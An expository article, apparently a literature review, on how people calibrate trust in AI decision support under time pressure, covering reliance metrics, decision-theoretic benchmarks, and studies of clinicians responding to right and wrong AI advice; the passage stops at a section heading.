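# Calibrating trust in AI decision support quickly when the stakes are high

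## What trust calibration is and why it sometimes has to be quick

Trust calibration is the process of matching one's trust in a machine to how trustworthy the machine is. Researchers first studied it among operators of automated equipment in aviation and industry, who usually worked with the same system long enough to learn how it behaved. Many people who now take advice from artificial intelligence (AI) don't have that time. A doctor on her first night shift at a new hospital may find an AI's reading attached to a scan and have a few minutes to choose a treatment. She has to decide whether to accept the reading without ever having seen the system be right or wrong.

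Armed forces face the same problem at a faster pace. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack, thanks in part to AI. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but many people must have shared the work, so the figure does not show how long anyone had for a single decision. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). For approval to protect anyone, the person who gives it must be able to tell good AI advice from bad.

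### The terms

In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) deliberately define trust narrowly, as how far a person believes that the AI's outputs are correct, or useful for the current goal, in the current situation. Trustworthiness is how far the outputs deserve that belief. It is a property of the system, but it varies from case to case. For example, an AI that reads scans may deserve a lot of trust on sharp images from a familiar type of scanner and very little on a blurred image from another type.

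Reliance means following the AI's advice when it differs from one's own judgment. *Trust in automation*, an influential 2004 review by Lee and See, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and lists several things that affect whether trust leads to reliance, including workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill. An operator may also trust a system and intend to use it, but not have time to engage it. So a researcher who watches someone ignore an AI in an emergency cannot conclude that the person distrusted it.

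Over-reliance means following the AI when one's own judgment, or a check, would have been the better bet. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation malfunctioned and whose crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Under-reliance is rejecting the AI when following it would have been the better bet, and here their example is the paper mill operators who refused to use automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The word "bet" matters in both definitions, because advice can be well worth following and still turn out wrong. (How to score reliance fairly, given this, is a matter of dispute.)

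Each error has a psychological tendency behind it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own search and judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the term to aviation research and says it later spread to medicine. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring algorithms, takes its formal definition from Mosier and colleagues. That definition covers omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine failed to flag it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong instruction from the machine.

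People can also trust an algorithm too little, which is known as algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, and that they turn away from the algorithm even when they have watched it outperform the human. Tomsett and colleagues cite conflicting work suggesting that only expert forecasters show this aversion, while lay people lean towards algorithmic advice. If that holds generally, it is a problem for high-stakes decisions, because experts make most of them.

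Because both errors are possible, neither raising nor lowering trust across the board solves the problem. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) emphasises whether users recognise when a system is reliable or unreliable, and adapt. Average trust can hide a failure to do this. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a doctor is 90% confident in it every time, so she always follows its advice. Her trust matches the system's overall record, but she also follows its advice in all ten cases where it is wrong. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and temporal specificity, which is how closely it follows changes in capability from moment to moment.

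The moment-to-moment version can take the form of a formula. *CRiDiT* (2026), a design for a testbed that tracks trust while a person uses an AI system, defines the gap at time $t$ as

$$\Delta_t = H_t - M_t$$

where $H_t$ is an estimate of the person's trust and $M_t$ an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness. A gap above some threshold $\tau$ counts as over-trust, a gap below $-\tau$ as under-trust, and anything between as well calibrated. Designers can set $\tau$ lower where the risks are higher. The subtraction is the easy part. Someone has to supply $M_t$, and how far this output deserves belief right now is exactly what the doctor on her first night does not know.

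"Calibration" has a second meaning in this field. Confidence calibration is a property of the AI. When a well-calibrated system attaches 80% confidence to its outputs, 80% of those outputs are right. *Uncertainty aware training to improve deep learning model calibration*, a paper on classifying heart scans, describes it as the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Users can still ignore the confidence figures of a well-calibrated system, and the figures may not be much help. If a model attaches 80% confidence to every output and is right 80% of the time, it is well calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help users identify the wrong outputs. An earlier experiment summarised in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) found that showing people the model's confidence helped calibrate their trust but did not by itself improve the decisions that person and model reached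 together.

Trust calibration needs a right answer to calibrate against, and Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that many real decisions have none. They imagine a hiker in fog, with a storm coming, who asks an AI which of two paths to take. The AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct. But that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust matched the AI's trustworthiness, but the outcome was still bad because path length was the wrong basis for choosing. Benk and Sokol accept trust calibration for what decision theorists call small-world problems, where the options and relevant facts are known or knowable, but object to using it beyond them.

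Calibrated trust seems to be limited in what it can achieve. A doctor can trust an AI too much or too little on whether a scan shows a bleed, which is a question with an answer. Whether the patient would want the operation is a different sort of question, and a doctor whose trust in the scan reader is perfectly calibrated can still get it wrong.

### From long acquaintance to quick judgment

Researchers in human-computer interaction worried at first about too little trust, because distrust held back adoption. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) describe how excessive trust also became a concern as systems grew more autonomous and opaque. Ergonomics specialists had been thinking about trust calibration since the 1980s, and the usual starting point is Muir's 1987 paper on trust between humans and machines.

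*Calibrating trust between humans and artificial intelligence systems* (Ingram, 2023) summarises four recommendations by Muir. The first is to help users perceive how trustworthy the system is, by training them in how it works and making its decisions easier to interpret. The second is to give them realistic standards by spelling out the limits of its performance. The third is to leave the human with clearly greater authority over decisions in the task. The fourth is to find the particular false beliefs behind any remaining miscalibration and correct them in training. This is sound advice for an employer with a stable workforce and a system that doesn't change, but two of the recommendations depend on training, and the fourth assumes there has been time to notice what users are getting wrong.

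Long use gives people the information on which they base trust. In their review, Lee and See sort this information into performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). They cite a study of operators adapting to new technology, whose trust rested first on trial and error, then on an understanding of how the technology operated, and finally on something like faith. Trial and error takes the most time of the three, and it is dangerous where a single error can kill.

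Tomsett and colleagues considered the case where that first stage is missing. They came from IBM, several universities and the British and American defence laboratories, and wrote for DAIS, a research programme on military coalitions. Coalitions form quickly, and the partners bring their own AI tools. The researchers identified four conditions that coalition operations impose.

An operation may produce plenty of raw data, but nobody has time to clean and label it all, so the models cannot be properly retrained for the place where they are now used. The situation also shifts during the operation, and data from one week may look unlike data from the week before. Adversaries may manipulate data to confuse the AI and, through it, the people it advises. The set of available tools keeps changing too. Networks in the field are slow and unreliable, so the AI runs on scattered low-power devices, and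 the tools an analyst can reach at any moment depend on her location, the state of the network and which tasks have priority. Some of those tools will belong to a partner, and she may never have used them.

Together, these conditions prevent people from learning by experience when an AI fails. To learn this, a person has to discover what Bansal and colleagues, cited by Tomsett and colleagues, call the AI's error boundary, which separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. This requires many cases, feedback on the results, and a boundary that stays in place. It is already hard with images, because the boundary rarely follows anything a person could easily describe. Scarce data and shifting conditions expose the AI to out-of-distribution inputs, meaning cases unlike those its developers trained it on, where past performance guarantees nothing. An adversary can look for cases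 where the AI fails despite its good record. An analyst who started using a partner's tool this morning has no record to go on.

Tomsett and colleagues define rapid trust calibration as calibrating trust quickly and adjusting it case by case when every decision carries high stakes. The military setting is extreme, but the doctor on her first night faces many of the same problems. Her tool is unfamiliar, and its developers may have trained it on patients unlike hers.

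### Reasons and uncertainty

If a person cannot learn an AI's limits by watching it, the system has to convey them. Tomsett and colleagues therefore treat the problem as one of communication and use Harold Lasswell's 1948 scheme, which breaks any communication down into who says what, in what form, to whom and with what effect. Braddock later added the circumstances and the purpose. Here the sender is the AI system, the receiver is the decision maker, and the purpose is a better decision. The scheme helps show where a finding applies. A result from students studying bar charts in a quiet room applies to one form, one kind of receiver and one set of circumstances, and in a command post at least the receiver and the circumstances are different.

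The authors propose showing users the reasons for an output and the uncertainty in it. DAIS's summary, *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes these as showing what the systems know and what they do not know.

The reasons behind an AI's output matter because the AI's task and the human's task are rarely the same. For example, developers might train a vision model to sort vehicles by type, while the analyst using it wants to know how dangerous an enemy force is. That depends on what the vehicles can do, which the model does not represent. The model will tend to confuse vehicles that look alike in the training images, even if their weapons are very different. An explanation that highlights the visual features behind an output can expose this mismatch.

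Two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the case itself, as with a coin toss. A classifier should report it when an image is of a familiar kind but lacks the features needed to tell one class from another. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the AI has not learned, and the classifier should report it when an image is unlike anything in its training set. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. People tend to use "sure" or "confident" for the epistemic kind and "chance" or "probability" for the aleatoric kind. In a coalition, epistemic uncertainty matters most because so many inputs will be new. Estimating it is a technical problem with several partial solutions.

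Tomsett and colleagues illustrate the two signals with an imagined case. An analyst is watching an area through cameras that feed a neural network, which identifies enemy vehicles. When the network classifies a vehicle, she sees from the explanation that the output depended on the camouflage pattern. She knows that the enemy uses several patterns and paints them on any type of vehicle, which the developers may not have known when they trained the network. So she infers that the classification may be wrong.

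Later the network classifies another vehicle, this time with high epistemic uncertainty. The enemy has introduced a new camouflage pattern that she does not know and that was absent from the training data. She can tell from the reported uncertainty not to trust this output. An explanation alone might have misled her, because the network's internal representation of such an unfamiliar input means little, so an explanation based on it may be meaningless too.

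The paper calls its example "somewhat contrived and overly simplified". In the first half, the explanation helped because the analyst already knew a fact about camouflage that contradicted it. A newcomer to the theatre would have seen a highlighted paint pattern and perhaps found it convincing. Even for the analyst, the explanation showed only that the network had a bad reason for its classification, which might still have been correct. The second half depends on the network detecting that the input is new. An enemy who repaints one vehicle in the familiar pattern of another could well get past that warning, leaving the explanation as the only signal. This is a decent argument for having both the explanation and the warning, but each can fail, and reading them takes time, which the example does not account for.

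Tomsett and colleagues wrote a Perspective, a journal format for argument and proposals, and ran no experiment. They acknowledge that some popular methods of explaining neural networks fail basic sanity checks, and that explanations can lead people to trust too much. They also cite a survey by van der Bles and colleagues, who found no systematic studies of how epistemic uncertainty affects decisions. In its summary, DAIS makes the stronger claim that people who use systems built this way will soon understand them well enough to know when to trust an output. The user research it reports is weak evidence for this, because it concerns which explanations people preferred (examples for images, audio and sensor data, and a technique called LIME for text). A test of the claim would give people right and wrong advice from an unfamiliar system, under time pressure, and count how often they follow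 each.

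## Setting the target and measuring reliance against it

Counting how often people follow right and wrong advice is of little use without a standard for what they should have done. That standard has to apply to individual cases, because a doctor must decide whether to follow a particular scan reading, and the system's average accuracy doesn't settle that. Relying on the AI is appropriate when it is more likely to be right than the person using it, allowing for the harm each kind of error would do.

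### How costs and information shape the rule

Costs can move the line a long way. Suppose a doctor reads a brain scan as clear and the AI flags a bleed. Let $p$ be the probability that there is a bleed, given everything in front of her, including her own reading and the flag. If missing a bleed costs $c_m$ and a false alarm costs $c_f$, she does better on average to act on the flag when

$$p > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

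If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. She should act on the flag even if she thinks it has only a 20% chance of being right. If she sees a bleed and the AI reports none, she should defer to the AI only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. So when they disagree, it can make sense for her to follow the AI readily if it flags a bleed and hardly ever if it reports none.

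The estimate of $p$ depends on what she knows. Fok and Weld (2023) consider several cases in *In Search of Verifiability*. If she knows only how well she and the AI have done in the past, the best she can do is always side with the one that has the better record. That can never produce complementary performance, in which a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. For that she needs information that varies from case to case. It may be a feature of the case, as when experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. It may also be the advice itself. Someone who knows that an AI almost never raises a false alarm can accept its alarms and scrutinise only its all-clears.

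Researchers disagree about how to grade people against such a rule. Many score each decision by its outcome, so following wrong advice always counts as over-reliance and rejecting right advice always counts as under-reliance. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and object that it penalizes people for bad luck. They describe two identical loan applications on which the AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so a loan officer who treats both alike gets one good mark and one bad one. They also imagine a person who is right 60% of the time, advised by an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. When the AI errs, outcome grading counts following it as a mistake, even though the person had good reason to follow it.

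Their alternative is strategy-graded reliance, which counts following the AI as appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person, whatever the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) likewise argues that any definition must allow for the limited information a decision-maker has at the time. This standard is fairer than grading by outcome, but it is harder to apply because it requires more than an answer key. It requires an estimate of how often the person and the AI are each right in cases like this one, and nobody on the ward has that estimate for an unfamiliar system.

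### Counting decisions when person and AI disagree

Most experimenters count outcomes, and the counts are still informative over many cases. In the usual design, the participant answers a case alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found this kind of design in 20.

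The first answer is there to reveal disagreement. If a doctor and an AI both read a scan as clear and she then reports it as clear, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI. For this reason *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines its measures only on cases where the first answer and the advice differ. The simplest is the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. Splitting the disagreements by who was right gives two more:

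$$\text{over-reliance rate} = \frac{\text{switches to wrong advice}}{\text{disagreements where the AI is wrong}}$$

$$\text{under-reliance rate} = \frac{\text{refusals of right advice}}{\text{disagreements where the AI is right}}$$

When the person and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. With more than two possible answers, both can be wrong, and the over-reliance rate is then normally calculated only from cases in which the person's initial answer was right. Some papers instead report the complements of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, called relative self-reliance (the share of wrong advice resisted) and relative AI reliance (the share of right advice accepted).

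The labels are not standard, so two papers can both report "40% over-reliance" when they have measured different things. About ten of the 22 experiments in the review used an older scheme that ignores the person's first answer, so it counts people as over-reliant even if they were already wrong and the AI only confirmed their answer. About ten others used rates based on disagreement.

How often people follow an AI's advice also reveals very little on its own. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They score 100% if they override it exactly where it is wrong, but 33.3% if they override it only where it is right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026),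 people talked through reasoning questions with a chatbot. Those who got no feedback on their answers were persuaded 48% of the time by a chatbot with a record of wrong advice and 38% of the time by one with a record of right advice, so the rate did not indicate which chatbot was the better adviser.

### Separating how often from when

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, set out to separate how often a person follows the AI from whether they follow it in the right cases. Their decision-maker sees a case $x$, a human answer $y^H$ (usually her own first answer) and the AI's answer $y^{AI}$, and picks one of the two answers as her final answer $a$. Her reliance level is the switch rate written as a probability:

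$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^H]$$

A scoring rule $S(a, y)$ gives the points for answering $a$ when the truth is $y$. It can charge more for a missed bleed than for a false alarm, so the framework has room for unequal costs. The rational baseline is the better of two crude policies, always trusting yourself and always trusting the AI:

$$R_\varnothing = \max\{\,E[S(y^H, y)],\; E[S(y^{AI}, y)]\,\}$$

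The rational benchmark $R$ is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who looks at each case and picks whichever answer has the better prospects:

$$R = \max_{a(\cdot)} E[S(a(x, y^H, y^{AI}), y)]$$

The difference, $\Delta = R - R_\varnothing$, is the most that choosing case by case can add. Real people score some lower figure $B$. To find out why, Guo and colleagues introduce $R^m(\gamma)$, the best score open to someone who ranks the cases perfectly but has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. The shortfall then splits in two:

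$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m(\gamma)}{\Delta} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m(\gamma) - B}{\Delta}$$

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

In an invented example, a doctor gives yes-or-no readings of a long run of scans and disagrees with the AI on 100 of them. Sixty of these are sharp images, and the AI is right on 90% of them (54 scans). The other 40 are blurred, and the AI is right on 40% of them (16 scans). Anyone can tell the sharp images from the blurred ones. Each right answer earns a point. The calculation leaves out the scans on which doctor and AI agree, because they add the same amount to every score.

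Following the AI every time earns 70 points, which is the baseline. The best rule is to follow it on the 60 sharp scans and keep one's own answer on the 40 blurred ones, which earns 54 + 24 = 78. The doctor also follows the AI 60 times, but it is right in 45 of those cases. She is right in 15 of the 40 cases where she keeps her own answer, so she scores 45 + 15 = 60.

| Policy on the 100 disagreements | Points | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate |
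|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep own answer | 30 | 0% | 100% |
| Always follow the AI | 70 | 100% | 0% |
| Follow on sharp scans only | 78 | 20% | 23% |
| The doctor | 60 | 50% | 36% |

By the conventional rates, the doctor trusts the AI both too much and too little, which makes it hard to know what to tell her. The rates also make even the best policy look faulty. Someone who applies it perfectly still accepts six wrong readings on sharp scans and refuses 16 right ones on blurred scans, which gives rates of 20% and 23%. The doctor's 50% and 36% should be compared with those rates, not with zero.

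Guo and colleagues' measures show more clearly what went wrong. The doctor's reliance level is 0.6, the same as under the best rule, so $R^m$ is 78 and her reliance loss is zero. Her discrimination loss is 18/8, or 2.25. A loss above 1 means that she scored below the baseline and would have done better with a crude policy. Telling her to trust the AI more or less would not fix the cause, which is that she follows it on the wrong scans. Teaching her to check the sharpness of the image could gain her 18 points.

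A reliance loss of zero means that someone who sorted the scans perfectly could follow the AI 60 times without losing points, but 60 is not necessarily the best number for someone who sorts as poorly as this doctor. If she stopped sorting and followed the AI every time, she would gain ten points, though she would accept all 30 of its errors. Telling a poor sorter to always defer can therefore raise her average score. But without sorting, she cannot score more than 70, whatever her general level of trust.

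Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 decisions on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with an AI that was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. The AI was right in roughly 62% of the disagreements, so these figures imply that people reached the correct answer in about half of them and would have done better by always adopting the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues attribute the shortfall to people distinguishing poorly between right and wrong advice and using too little advice overall.

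Guo and colleagues tried their framework on three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had given people questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations raised scores when the AI was right and lowered them when it was wrong, and Bansal's team suspected that explanations caused over-reliance. Guo's team found that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

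The second experiment, by Lai and Tan, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI that was consistently better at it than they were. The benchmark was barely above the baseline, so people had almost nothing to gain by adding their own judgment. This made the experiment a poor test of complementary performance, however well people used the AI's advice. A hospital could estimate $\Delta$ before it trains anyone, because if $\Delta$ is close to zero, teaching staff when to overrule the AI will not improve results.

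In the third, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Measures based on disagreement require an initial answer, and asking for one changes how people use the advice, so rates from such experiments may not carry over to a ward where the AI's reading appears with the scan.

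The benchmark is also difficult to compute. When every case is unique, as with free text, a simple calculation in effect assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows the answers in advance, which inflates the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues treat that result as an upper bound. They get a lower bound by grouping similar cases, and report that their conclusions hold with both. The framework covers only a choice between the human's answer and the AI's, so it does not suit a drug dose or a risk estimate, where people often settle on something in between. It also can't show whether a person with a high discrimination loss has misjudged the AI or herself.

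### Why questionnaires are a poor substitute

It is much easier to ask people how much they trust a system. But a rating of five out of seven describes their general level of trust, while the target is a rule for when to rely on the system in particular cases. The doctor in the example could give the same rating whether she followed the AI on sharp scans or at random. Raees and Papangelis add that people may express high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

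Ratings also predict behaviour only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice, which leaves more than 80% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. The correlation was negative within each of the three explanation conditions, and significantly so in two. If both results use the same scores, the positive overall correlation must come from differences between the conditions, and the questionnaire did not help identify which individuals would follow the advice.

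*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people's general propensity to trust, a personality trait, did not predict their reliance on AI either.

Self-reports can also miss the effect of a deadline, which is a serious fault when people have only minutes. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 40 freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four hours. Because this work has many steps and no single piece of advice to accept or reject, the researchers defined reliance as the fraction of steps saved by using AI, $(m-n)/m$, where $m$ is the estimated number of steps without AI and $n$ is the number the developer actually took. Reliance averaged 0.451 under the short deadline and 0.308 under the long one, but the developers' ratings of their own mental load were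 almost the same (3.63 and 3.56). The measure depends on simulated steps, although human judges found over 85% of a sample plausible.

Asking people why they acted as they did helps explain behaviour that has already been measured. For example, a doctor who ignored an AI can say whether she distrusted it or ran out of time.

### What measures of influence add

A behavioural measure can mislead too if it records only whether the final answer matches the advice. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, reanalysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. In one study, radiologists looking for knee injuries on MRI scans gave final answers that matched the AI's in 71% of cases. In another, orthopaedic doctors looking for spinal fractures on X-rays matched their AI in 72%. By this measure the two systems had nearly the same effect. But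 the radiologists had changed their answer to match the AI in only 3% of cases, and the orthopaedic doctors in 19%. The radiologists were right 79% of the time unaided and their AI 80% of the time, so most of their agreement came from reaching the same answer independently.

To separate influence from coincidence, Campagner and colleagues define an influence index. Let $A$ be a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Then

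$$\text{influence index} = A(\text{final answer}, \text{AI}) - A(\text{first answer}, \text{AI})$$

It came to 0.27 for the X-rays and zero for the MRI scans. The MRI subgroups in the same paper range from 0.03 to 0.18, so it is safer to read the MRI result as small than as zero. The X-ray figure is rough because that study had only seven doctors and 12 images.

The index measures movement towards the AI whether or not the AI is right, so the researchers also measure whether people rely on it too much or too little. One measure, self-anchoring bias, covers cases where people's first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right, and compares how often they refuse the advice with how often they accept it. A score well above 1 means that they mostly refuse, and the radiologists scored 6.94. Their score for automation bias, which compares how often people accept wrong advice with how often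 they refuse it, was 0.02. These radiologists tended to ignore the AI, but an organisation that knew only the 71% agreement might have warned them against following it blindly.

Campagner and colleagues also try to take in the cases where person and AI agree from the start, on the grounds that advice can change a person's confidence without changing the answer. In their appropriate reliance score a clinician earns credit for moving to right advice and for ending up right against wrong advice. Where the two agreed all along, she earns credit if her confidence rose and they were both right, or fell and they were both wrong. A second formula corrects the score for luck:

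$$\text{appropriate influence} = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{appropriate reliance}}{1 - E[\text{appropriate reliance}]}$$

The expectation $E$ is the score people would get if the advice had no effect on them, so a value of zero means no better than chance. Three of the four studies had negative values, and the MRI study had the lowest, at −0.59.

That verdict is probably too harsh. The chance model assumes that confidence always changes and is equally likely to rise or fall. A radiologist who was right and fully confident, and stayed so when the AI agreed, gets no credit for that scan, even though she made no obvious mistake. The influence index and the two bias measures are easier to interpret.

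Campagner and colleagues criticise Guo and colleagues for leaving out half of appropriate reliance, the rejection of wrong advice. The reliance level alone does leave this out, but a person who accepts wrong advice loses points, and those points appear in the discrimination loss, as they did for the doctor in the example.

### Testing the person and the AI together

An average over all cases can hide the fatal ones. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe Joint Activity Testing, a method that keeps these cases visible, which they have developed at Ohio State University since 2020. It measures how people perform with an AI over a range of difficult cases, and separates the cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly.

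Their largest test, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, involved 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient, up to a maximum of 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who went on to have an emergency and low concern for those who did not. The test used four displays, all of which showed the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. One had no AI assistance, one added a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, one added annotations that picked out relevant data, and one added both.

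Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Some of the worst results came on cases that nurses without AI handled easily. Nurses who saw a misleading prediction rated emergencies as routine and routine cases as emergencies. The annotations did not prevent these errors. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the prediction as a solid red bar and quotes Rayo's remark that it "swept everything else away", even when the data beside it contradicted it.

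Morey and colleagues suggest, based on a follow-up analysis, that this happened because participants could not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong, not because they were lazy or consciously let the AI decide. In Guo and colleagues' terms, this is discrimination loss. The participants were mostly undergraduates rating old cases, not treating patients, so the exact percentages may not hold for experienced staff.

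An average would have concealed the problem. Suppose an AI gives its best kind of prediction in 90 cases out of 100 and its most misleading kind in the other ten. Using the midpoints of the two ranges, a 60% gain and a 108% loss, we get an average improvement of about 43%. A hospital that saw only this average would buy the system without learning that its nurses now judged patients far worse than before in one case out of ten.

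The practical rule is to test people and AI together and report the results separately for good, middling and bad advice. A hospital could do this with old cases whose outcomes it knows. It should deliberately include enough AI errors, because an AI that is right 95% of the time is wrong in only about one of 20 random cases. It also needs answers from comparable staff who have not seen the AI's output, since *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out that judging a human-AI pair requires independent decisions from both on representative cases. Hand-picking AI errors shows how staff respond to bad advice but exaggerates how often they will get it, so the hospital has to weight each kind of case by its real frequency before calculating a baseline. Staff also need to work at the pace of a real shift, because people may rely on an AI differently under a deadline.

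Morey and colleagues admit that such tests are slower and more costly than scoring an algorithm alone. Their laboratory's other projects have mostly used 20 to 30 participants, which a large hospital could probably manage, though estimates from so few people will be rough. The team also warns against simply patching each failure a test finds. No test covers every situation and patches can introduce new faults, so staff must still be able to recognise and recover from errors that nobody foresaw.

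All of this work happens before the emergency, because the doctor on her first night cannot calculate a benchmark with a patient in front of her. But if a test has shown that the AI is more accurate than the staff on sharp scans and less accurate on blurred ones, a colleague can tell her so in one sentence at the start of the shift.

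## How professionals respond to right and wrong advice

In Morey and colleagues' intensive care test, misleading predictions made nurses far worse at judging patients, but most of the nurses were still students. Hospitals and armies that keep a human in charge are relying on fully trained people to do better. Researchers have tested how radiologists, surgeons and family doctors respond to wrong advice, and how kidney specialists and emergency dispatchers respond to right advice. The evidence on soldiers is thinner and comes mainly from accident inquiries and journalism.

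### Wrong advice in medicine

Later work often returns to *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to read with help from a supposed AI. The researchers had in fact chosen the suggestions themselves. Each suggestion was a grade on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and the radiologists then gave their own grade. The suggestions were right for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

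| Radiologists | Right grades after right advice | Right grades after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's advice was right, the three experience groups performed almost equally well. A hospital that observed its radiologists only while the AI was working well would conclude that experience made no difference. When the advice was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of the images wrong.

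These figures probably overstate the harm. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that the researchers did not compare the results with readings done without AI. Some of the 12 images may have been hard, and the radiologists might have misgraded them even without AI. A wrong grade also does not always mean a missed cancer, because the scale has several steps. And a clinic would soon stop using an AI that is wrong on 30% of images.

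Dratsch's radiologists always had a suggestion from the AI, but an AI can also mislead by failing to flag anything, which produces the omission errors described earlier. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed a cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Many of these readers may never have examined the spot closely enough to form their own opinion, which is a different failure from weighing the AI's opinion and deferring to it.

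In actual screening, however, AI support has done well. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women in the Swedish breast screening programme to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, as missed ones would, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76 with usual reading). This is compatible with the experiments, which measured what happens when the AI is wrong, because the trial measured the net result with a system that is usually right. A radiologist could be badly misled on a small number of images and still find more cancers over a year. MASAI did not report how its readers responded to the images the AI got wrong.

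Morais, Godbole and colleagues showed 19 surgeons still frames from robotic gallbladder removals, with mock AI overlays suggesting where to cut. The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of the right ones, according to *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary of the paper by the surgical newsletter STITCHES. They erred in both directions, and their acceptance rate was only 16 percentage points higher for right overlays than for wrong ones.

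The surgeons' overall score was 65.4%. If that is the average of their results on right and wrong overlays, about 69% of the overlays must have been right, so a surgeon who accepted every one would have scored 69%, slightly better than these surgeons did by using their judgment. But this score counts both kinds of error equally, even though rejecting a good line may delay the operation by a few seconds and following a bad one can injure the bile duct. It can therefore make sense to reject some good advice to avoid the bad, but these surgeons accepted three in five of the bad lines. They were looking at still images and could not move the camera or wait for a better view, as they could in an operation.

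A second study of surgeons had better results, which may be partly due to the kind of advice the AI gave. Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, used a working AI that coloured in the pancreas and nearby blood vessels but left the choice of incision to the surgeon. Twenty surgeons drew an incision line on a plain image, then another on the AI-enhanced version. Three experts graded the lines without knowing which were drawn with the AI. The odds of an unsafe line were 75% lower with the AI, even though its outlines of the vessels overlapped poorly with the true ones. But the plain image always came first, so part of the gain may come from seeing the same case twice. The study shows that the tool can help, but not how surgeons would react if it coloured the wrong structure,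 because the researchers planted no errors.

### How much of the error the AI causes

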